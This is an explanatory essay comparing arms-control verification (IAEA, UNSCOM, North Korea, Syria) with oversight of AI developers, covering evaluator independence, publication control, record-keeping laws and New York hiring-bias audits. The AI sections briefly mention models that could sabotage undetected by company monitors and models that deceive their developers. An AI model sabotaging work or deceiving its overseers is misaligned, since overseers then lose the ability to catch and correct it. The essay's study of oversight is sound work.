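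The International Atomic Energy Agency can protect its credibility by checking the evidence governments give it and publishing the results even when those governments dislike them. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, had supplied the documents. A monitor's willingness to contradict its largest contributor gives others a stronger reason to believe it than any statement about its independence.

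The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments much more heavily. They lent it most of its experts, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane on its behalf. Iraqi security units moved evidence ahead of inspections, so some inspectors carried scanners to listen to the units' radio traffic for the commission's own work.

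In January 1999 US officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. That March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge.

Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and the accusation was now partly true, though this did not invalidate their findings about weapons. Even a government with no banned weapons would have had good reason to keep such inspectors away from its military headquarters. Governments that wanted to end the inspections could cite the spying instead of arguing about the evidence. It is hard to say how much damage the affair did by itself, since Iraq was already obstructing inspections and the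 inspectors had left before reports of the spying appeared.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in exchange. Iraq funded the inspectors through its oil sales, as the Gujarati plants had funded their auditors, but it could not choose them or stop the payments. Who pays for monitoring seems to matter much less than who can stop the funding.

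### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

AI companies choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, six days after Altman promised outsiders employee-like access, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's first condition is meaningful independence, which means that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie its payment to what it finds. The other conditions are that each company should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, let them publish and speak directly to its board, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors. Some signatories work for evaluation groups that would benefit from these terms, although the terms would also restrict whom those groups could do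 business with.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture fits the first condition poorly. Anthropic pays for the work directly, which it says is because of the work's "importance and urgency", according to CNBC (2026). Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, under a commercial partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. An unfavourable report could therefore cost Accenture more than an evaluation fee. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

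METR is much more financially independent of the companies. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. CNBC reports that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Apollo Research's position is less simple because it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but has a stated social purpose. It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off any evaluation of that company.

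The possibility of an acquisition can give an evaluator a stake in the company it assesses. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might make another offer.

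An unpaid evaluator can still lose access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on both of the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

METR and Redwood Research said after their Hugging Face investigation that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Their concern was partly public-spirited, since an industry that stopped inviting investigators would be harder to check, but it also gave them a reason to soften an unfavourable report. Their admission helps readers interpret the report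 and probably makes them more credible, even though it shows that they were not fully independent.

### Who decides what gets published

A company can choose the evidence that readers see even if it doesn't choose the conclusion. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. The note gives readers a reason to be careful, but they can't learn from it what the post would have contained without that requirement.

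In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

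Anthropic has a practical reason to distinguish between old and new evaluators, since newcomers may not know what information would help a competitor. But a right to approve reports is most dangerous when the evaluator is new and needs the company's goodwill to build a reputation.

Under Apollo's more detailed agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publicly explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

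Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would miss a certain kind of sabotage, and OpenAI removes the examples because they reveal how the monitors work. Readers couldn't test the conclusion and would have to trust Apollo, so Apollo's independence matters more when redaction is heavier. It also matters who decides whether a redaction protects a secret or only spares the company embarrassment. If OpenAI decides, Apollo's main protection is its right to complain in public.

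The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the logs. If the logs are missing, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

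This rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that nobody can check in its records, which are the claims evaluators most need to discuss with staff. The rule has a fair justification, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report can do real damage. But a report could reduce that risk by labelling the engineer's account as unconfirmed.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. The time limit may be as valuable as the list of permitted reasons. A company that can take six months to review a report may have released its next model by then, which can make the report irrelevant even if nothing is redacted.

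### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and two other safety employees, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The former employees say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the same post, which is reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations,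 and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. The three sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter stating that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

OpenAI denies this account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that nobody had lost their job for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what the additional misconduct was.

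Outsiders can't tell who is right, because a company may have good reasons not to publish a personnel investigation and former employees may leave out facts that count against them. But OpenAI's statement that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group implies that such sharing was part of it. Other employees therefore know that contact with an evaluator can contribute to a dismissal, but not what kind of contact is forbidden. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, but such fear would be a reasonable response to an unclear rule even if the dismissals were justified.

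The minimum conditions in the evaluators' letter don't fully solve this problem. They include candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but the protection from retaliation covers the evaluators and doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A company could also state in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and have someone outside management review any dismissal that involves such a conversation.

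### Remedies when there are few evaluators

The Gujarat experiment suggests that the checked party should not choose or pay its auditor, and that some of the auditor's work should be repeated. AI companies and governments could copy parts of this, but they have far fewer evaluators to work with.

**Pooled funding** is probably the easiest part to copy. Companies would pay into a fund according to a fixed formula, and someone else would hire the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, supports pooling because she fears a repeat of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. A pool would stop a company from cutting off an evaluator's fee, but the company could still refuse to let that evaluator back in, so the fund would also need some power over which evaluators are assigned to which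 companies.

Random assignment would provide that power, but it works best when evaluators are interchangeable. In the experiment's first year, 42 certified firms audited plants in the sample, and more of them volunteered for the new scheme than it needed. Two separate six-person teams at each of the five Accord signatories other than Nvidia would require 60 people, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An expert in biological weapons also could not replace an expert in models that deceive their developers. A fund could instead choose among the few evaluators qualified for each task and let the company object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. Reuters reports that negotiators have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would worsen the shortage and make each evaluator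 more dependent on one company.

**Repeat checks** need fewer people. Suppose a first team reports on 20 claims, and a second team then re-examines four of them, chosen at random after the first has finished. If the first team had slanted five of its 20 conclusions, the second team's sample would have a 72% chance of including at least one of them. But the second team would also have to recognise the slant. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that the auditor had misreported. AI evaluators have no such agreed measurements, so two honest teams might easily disagree. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, describes the assessment of more complex systems as "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A second team could still check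 simpler things, such as whether the first had read the transcripts it claimed to have read and whether its counts were right.

Repeating the tests can also be expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several AI agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits.

**Licensing** has the most political support. In September California adopted standards for "independent verification organizations" and a registry of AI auditors, through bills that Anthropic and OpenAI supported. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also provides for such organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft parts of the federal bill, proposes that the government license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government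 oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

But Gujarat's auditors were already certified, could serve one client only for a limited time, and could lose their right to work. They still misreported constantly, because plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone tested their readings. A licence probably does little unless the licensing body regularly checks the evaluator's work and is willing to withdraw the licence. It is doubtful that the body would be willing, because there are so few evaluators that suspending one might leave a company with nobody qualified to check it.

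More evaluators are coming. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. A larger field would make it possible to assign evaluators at random, and would make the threat of losing a licence more credible. But it would also give companies more options if they still choose their own evaluators, and new evaluators may find, as Gujarat's auditors did, that being lenient wins them business.

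## Records, declarations and how they are tested

An honest monitor with good access still needs records to check his observations against. Suppose the town wants to know whether the quarry blasted after five on any day last year. Without records from the quarry, the official has to search every afternoon of the year for signs of a late blast. If the quarry's permit requires it to log every blast and the explosive used, he can compare the log with the neighbour's microphone readings and the supplier's invoices, and investigate only the days on which they disagree.

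The town can also enforce a second rule, the quarry's duty to keep a full log, even if the official never finds out whether the bang at 5.20 was a blast or a lorry. Suppose the supplier delivered 900 kilograms of explosive, the log shows 650 used, and 50 remain in the store. Either somebody left blasts out of the log or somebody took 200 kilograms without recording it. The quarry has broken its duty in both cases.

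A declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds or does, has the same uses. It also commits the party to one version of events before the party knows what the monitor can find out.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear plants do the quarry's sum with much more care. The operator keeps the accounts, the state reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors check them. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, a year's account has five steps:

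1. The operator measures the opening stock, say 500 kilograms.
2. It adds the plutonium that arrives during the year, 8,000 kilograms.
3. It subtracts what leaves as product or waste, 7,900 kilograms. The books now show 600 kilograms.
4. It measures the closing stock and finds 560 kilograms.
5. It subtracts the closing stock from the book figure. The remaining 40 kilograms are "material unaccounted for".

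A difference of 40 kilograms is five significant quantities, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has stolen plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error. At a plant of this size, a 1% error is 80 kilograms. If that is one standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, the plant will show a difference of at least 40 kilograms, in either direction, in about six years out of ten even if nothing has been stolen.

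If inspectors investigated only when more than 132 kilograms appeared to be missing, an honest plant would trigger an investigation by chance one year in 20. Stealing 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, would raise the probability of an investigation only from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing from the accounts alone.

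Taking stock more often makes it easier to detect a theft that happens all at once. The plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, so a 1% error is under 7 kilograms. Ignoring errors in the stocktaking itself, that month's account would have about a one-in-three chance of revealing a theft of 8 kilograms. But 12 monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give a plant with no theft a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. More frequent stocktaking is also much less useful against gradual theft. If a thief takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, adding up the 12 accounts gives about a 10% chance of detecting it, and only if the errors are independent. If the same badly calibrated instrument causes the error every month, the errors add up too, and the uncertainty for the year is back to 80 kilograms.

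Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. Once they have measured a can of plutonium and sealed it, they can rely on that measurement while the seal is intact. Cameras over doors and cranes show whether a container left by a route that the accounts don't cover. An operator who wants to exploit the 80-kilogram uncertainty has to get the plutonium past these seals and cameras, even though they don't make the measurements more precise. But inspectors can't seal liquid flowing through a pipe, and if a camera fails, they may have to measure everything in the room again.

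The operator may also falsify the accounts. If it steals 8 kilograms and overstates its closing stock by the same amount, nothing will appear to be missing from the books. Inspectors guard against this by measuring a random sample of items themselves and comparing their results with the operator's. A small unexplained difference in the accounts is reassuring only if somebody independent has tested the figures.

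### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It admitted separating about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). Its officials said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods and that they had separated it in one operation in the spring of 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes in which technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 at about 5% a year. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Plutonium purified two years before the test should contain about one atom of americium-241 for every ten of plutonium-241. The samples pointed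 to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Two other comparisons contradicted the declaration. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same rods, they should have contained the same proportion of plutonium-240, but the proportions differed. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which implied that the rods had contained more plutonium.

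North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor had burned its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but it could not explain the glove boxes. The agency asked for the plant's operating records, the obvious way to settle the matter, but Albright reports that North Korea supplied few.

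The samples showed that the declaration was incorrect, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. There might be a few tens of grams if the extra plutonium came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) could not rule out either amount. Measuring the waste would have narrowed the range, because every separation leaves waste that the operator cannot alter. But North Korea refused to let inspectors sample the two sites where they suspected it was. Satellite photographs showed that somebody had covered one site with earth and landscaped it. At the other, somebody had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, turning that floor into a basement.

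In 1994 the IAEA had another chance to check North Korea's account, using the fuel in the larger reactor. It wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, which would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea said. North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly and offered to let inspectors sample the rods from the storage pond. The inspectors refused because they would no longer know where in the core each rod had been, which made the rods nearly useless as evidence.

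### Syria's declaration, amended for 12 years

Syria submitted its chemical weapons declaration on 23 October 2013, according to the OPCW (2023). The declaration listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries then helped to destroy. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to resolve gaps and contradictions in the declaration. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* describes the team's task as verifying that Syria's declarations are accurate and complete.

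The team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and Syria kept revising it. Al-Bab (2020), a blog on Arab affairs, recounts that Syria first declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after "consultations" with the OPCW. After almost three years, inspectors had detected four more chemical agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained. By January 2022, Syria had submitted 17 amendments, and 20 of the 24 issues on the inspectors' list were still open, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 20 amendments by October 2024.

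A single amendment is weak evidence of bad faith. A government with poor records may find an old mistake and correct it, and a monitor who treats every correction as an admission of cheating will discourage honest ones. Monitors learn more from who found the mistake. When a government repeatedly admits something only after inspectors have detected it, as Syria did with the fifth agent, it is probably declaring what it thinks they already know.

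Comparison alone had little effect on what Syria disclosed about the most serious gaps. In July 2023 the OPCW was still waiting for an explanation of a chemical it had detected at a research centre in Barzah in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. At a meeting that month, Britain's delegate said that the whereabouts of several hundred tons of chemical warfare agent remained unclear.

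Syria's change of government in December 2024 gave inspectors much more evidence. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the position in May 2026. Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved, and had visited over 20 of them. The new authorities had handed over 37 sealed boxes of documents, three of which held more than 7,500 pages. Inspectors had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and thousands more pages of documents. Nineteen of 26 issues were still open, only one fewer than in 2022.

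UN News (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, credited the discovery to the new government's documents and access. In June, Syria added to its declaration a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. According to the UN transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Nakamitsu told the Security Council in September that inspectors had found that the stock matched the new declaration and had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

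Syria's foreign minister said his government "took the initiative" in correcting the declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The government made the correction after the inspectors' discovery, but it had helped them make that discovery, so the credit seems fair.

The June declaration does not close the largest gap. The American delegate described the munitions awaiting destruction as empty, so they account for none of the missing agent. Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported that inspectors identified more equipment in early November that they think was probably for producing or using chemical weapons. The foreign minister says Assad's government hid or destroyed records. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would ever be possible (*New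 Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

The OPCW's method still deserves some credit. Its staff did not find the bombs while Assad was in power, but for more than a decade they refused to call Syria's declaration accurate and complete, so anyone who read their reports had reason to doubt it.

### What AI companies must write down

AI laws mostly require companies to describe their models and how they manage risks. They require much less raw evidence of what a model did.

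| Rules | What companies must keep | For how long | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events; technical documentation | Logs at least six months; documentation ten years | Due 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Current documentation of design, training, data and test results | Ten years for a copy held by a non-EU company's representative | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
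| EU Code of Practice | Old versions of the documentation; details of evaluations and safeguards; records of serious incidents | Ten years; at least five for incidents | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Full text of any published safety document that the company redacts | Five years | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Five years | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

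Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It doesn't list those events for most systems. But for software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the log must include when each use started and ended, which database the software searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A monitor can tell at once whether such a log is complete, but would have to argue about whether a hiring tool's log should include each applicant's score.

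For general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to document the model's architecture, the training method, the origin of the data and the computing power used. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. Developers of the most capable models must add their evaluation results. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, these developers should also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. They need not keep those records in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

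California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They also send the state government summaries of the risks from using models internally, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. These submissions are useful as records because the company cannot quietly revise the state's copy.

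The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after they stopped deploying the model. The governor's amendments replaced most of the bill with provisions modelled on California's, which contain no such requirement. This was a loss for auditors, because repeating a test is the best way to check the reported result.

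A false record can be a breach under these laws too. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and can seek up to $1 million per violation. Proving that a company misreported a test result should be much easier than proving that its safeguards were inadequate.

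### What an auditor could reconstruct

Suppose an auditor in 2028 examines a model that a company released in 2026. The EU documentation would give her the company's account of how it built the model, what data and computing power it used, which tests it ran before release and what they showed. If the company signed the Code, she could check old versions of the documentation to see when that account changed. She could also compare what the company told the AI Office with what it published in California and with any incident reports. If it had given the two governments different test results, it would need to explain why.

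She probably could not reconstruct what happened during training. None of these rules specifically requires a company to keep training transcripts, the rewards a model received, intermediate checkpoints, or full logs of what models did inside the company. Apollo needs such material to test its claims about OpenAI's training and internal use. A company that has not separately agreed to preserve this material could delete much of it before an evaluator arrived. The EU's documentation duties apply to models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

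Tests that a company ran but never wrote up are even harder to detect. If it ran a dangerous-capability test five times and documented only the most favourable result, the documentation would look complete. An auditor would need the computer logs of all the runs to notice the other four.

An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool discriminated against her might complain after seven months. By then, the employer could have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer. The technical documentation would still describe how the tool was supposed to work, but not what it did with her application.

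Almost all these records come from the company, so they are better for testing whether its account is consistent than whether it is complete. Records of chip use might eventually give auditors an outside check on how much training took place, but auditors do not yet have evidence comparable to americium in a glove box.

### Testing a record system

Inspectors and auditors should first check whether a record was made at the time of the events it describes. An explanation written after an accusation can be fitted to it more easily than a log that a machine wrote as events happened. This is why North Korea's account of the mixed waste was weaker evidence than operating records from 1990 would have been. The Code allows companies to compile records on request, which is harmless if they only gather old documents, but less so if staff write the reasons for a decision after the AI Office has asked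 about it.

The party should also be unable to alter the record without leaving a trace. One inexpensive method is to compute a short digital fingerprint each day from that day's log and the previous day's fingerprint, then send it to an outsider. If somebody edits a March entry in June, the recomputed fingerprints will not match the outsider's copies from the date of that entry onward. The outsider can detect the change without reading the log. The method cannot detect events that nobody logged or entries that were false when made. Signatories to the Code are asked to protect their documentation only from "unintended alterations", not from deliberate ones, which should worry an auditor most.

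The strongest test of a record is to compare it with an independent source. The supplier's invoices are a good check on the quarry's log unless the supplier belongs to the quarry owner's brother. A second log from the same company is a weak check if one engineer can edit both. At an AI company, an auditor could compare the safety team's list of test runs with the finance department's computing bills, which staff keep for a different purpose and would have less reason to falsify.

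The party should keep a record long enough for someone to ask the right question about it. Inspectors were still looking for Syrian documents 13 years after the declaration. Six months is short for a hiring log, since an applicant may learn only much later that others with her background fared badly too. Keeping everything forever is expensive and can endanger privacy, but a company could keep a random sample for years, and everything related to a complaint or incident until it is resolved.

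Finally, the record has to be small enough for somebody to read. By October 2026 Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents. An analyst reading 200 a day would need at least 500 working days to read them all. An AI company can far more easily give an evaluator more transcripts than anyone could read, without hiding anything. Sampling and automated searches help, but it is better to design the records so that a reader can start with a few totals and then check the entries behind them. For example, the operator of a plutonium plant summarizes a year's work as four quantities and a difference, and the inspectors then choose which cans to open.

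## Compliance audits and how to check them

Good records are of little use until somebody compares them with the rules. A compliance audit is a structured way of comparing a party's conduct or records with stated requirements. Suppose the council hires an auditor to check last year's blasting at the quarry. She works through seven steps:

1. **Scope.** She decides what to cover, say both pits from January to December.
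2. **Criteria.** She writes down the requirement, which is no explosives after 5 p.m.
3. **Sample.** She picks 60 of the year's 250 working days at random.
4. **Evidence.** For each day, she compares the quarry's log with the microphone readings and the invoices.
5. **Finding.** She concludes that the quarry blasted late on two of the 60 days, or on none.
6. **Grade of assurance.** She says how far anyone can rely on that. Accountants distinguish "reasonable" assurance, in which the auditor states that the party complied, from "limited" assurance, in which she states only that she saw nothing to suggest otherwise.
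7. **Report.** She sends the council her result and her method.

People often skip the sixth step, even though a clean sample can be weak evidence of compliance. If the quarry blasted late on five of the 250 days, a sample of 60 days would miss all five about a quarter of the time. An auditor who found no late blasts would have good reason to say that late blasting wasn't routine, but little reason to say it never happened.

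The choice of what to audit also matters. An auditor of hiring software could examine the system, by measuring whether it rejects more women than men. She could examine the company's procedures, such as whether anyone tests each new version before recruiters use it. Or she could look for evidence against a claim the company has made, such as "our software is unbiased". A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, software that treats men and women alike today may stop doing so after the next update if nobody tests it.

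### What New York requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that followed require an audit every year. For software that selects applicants, the auditor first calculates the share selected from each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. For software that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

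US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the city did not adopt it or any other pass mark. The city's guidance states that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit results, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

The city therefore specified the arithmetic and left most of the other steps open. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor, or a future standards body, has to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do not require any particular level of assurance. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the audited side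 hires them, as in Gujarat.

A bias audit is therefore closer to a measurement than to a compliance audit. An employer can breach only the duties to have the audit done, publish a summary and notify applicants.

### How employers leave the law's scope

The duty applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as an employer relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

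Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a written test 30% each. That employer needs an audit, but another employer that buys the same software and weights all three equally does not. Each employer determines its own weights, and no outsider sees them.

This definition had an immediate effect. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) quotes an auditor who had several clients put their audits aside once the final rules appeared, saying their staff had enough say in the decisions. Other companies discussed switching the software off for New York jobs or showing the results only to applicants. The claim that staff had enough say is open to challenge. If software ranks 500 applications and recruiters open only the top 30, a lawyer told Fleischer-Black, the employer has arguably relied on the software alone to reject the other 470.

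### Why a missing audit is not a breach

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites for audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about the software. Most of the employers recruit Cornell graduates. The study found 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

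Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance" rather than 95% non-compliance, because nobody outside can tell whether an employer without a visible audit has complied. The employer may use no such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It may have posted the audit where a student couldn't find it. Or it may be in breach, because it has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding an audit it has.

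The share of employers that met the duty to publish audits could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers in the study, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that published them. The study can't narrow this range much. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but an employer avoiding the law would say the same.

One respondent said that, to comply, it does not use such software for jobs in New York, though it does elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers also gave up the software, although the city had not yet brought any enforcement action. The law changed some conduct, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software discriminated less.

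A public register of audits would help people find them, but it would not solve the problem of scope. The city could partly solve that by requiring every employer that uses scoring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short declaration with the weights they rely on. A missing declaration would still be ambiguous, but filing a false one would be a breach, and an inspector could prove it from the employer's hiring records.

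### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. These came from 44 reports by 11 known auditors, and the employers included only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Wright and colleagues, who found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The samples differ, and Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, each of which can contain up to 23 ratios. If every ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 42% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

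A low ratio isn't always informative either. In an example from the city's rules, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such jumps, but it also means many audits include no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

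Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. In the same example, the software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but it also assesses 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected every one, the true ratio would be 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that this worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

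Some audits contain no evidence about real applicants. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use "test data" instead. The city set no standards for test data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which tends to show every group doing about equally well, whatever the software does to real people. Employers may also share an audit based on pooled data, so an applicant often can't tell how much of the data came from the company she is applying to.

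Other faults were visible in the published tables. If an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Dividing by a lower rate can hide a disparity. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, a group with a rate of 45% should have a ratio of 0.75, but an auditor who divides by another group's 50% will report 0.9.

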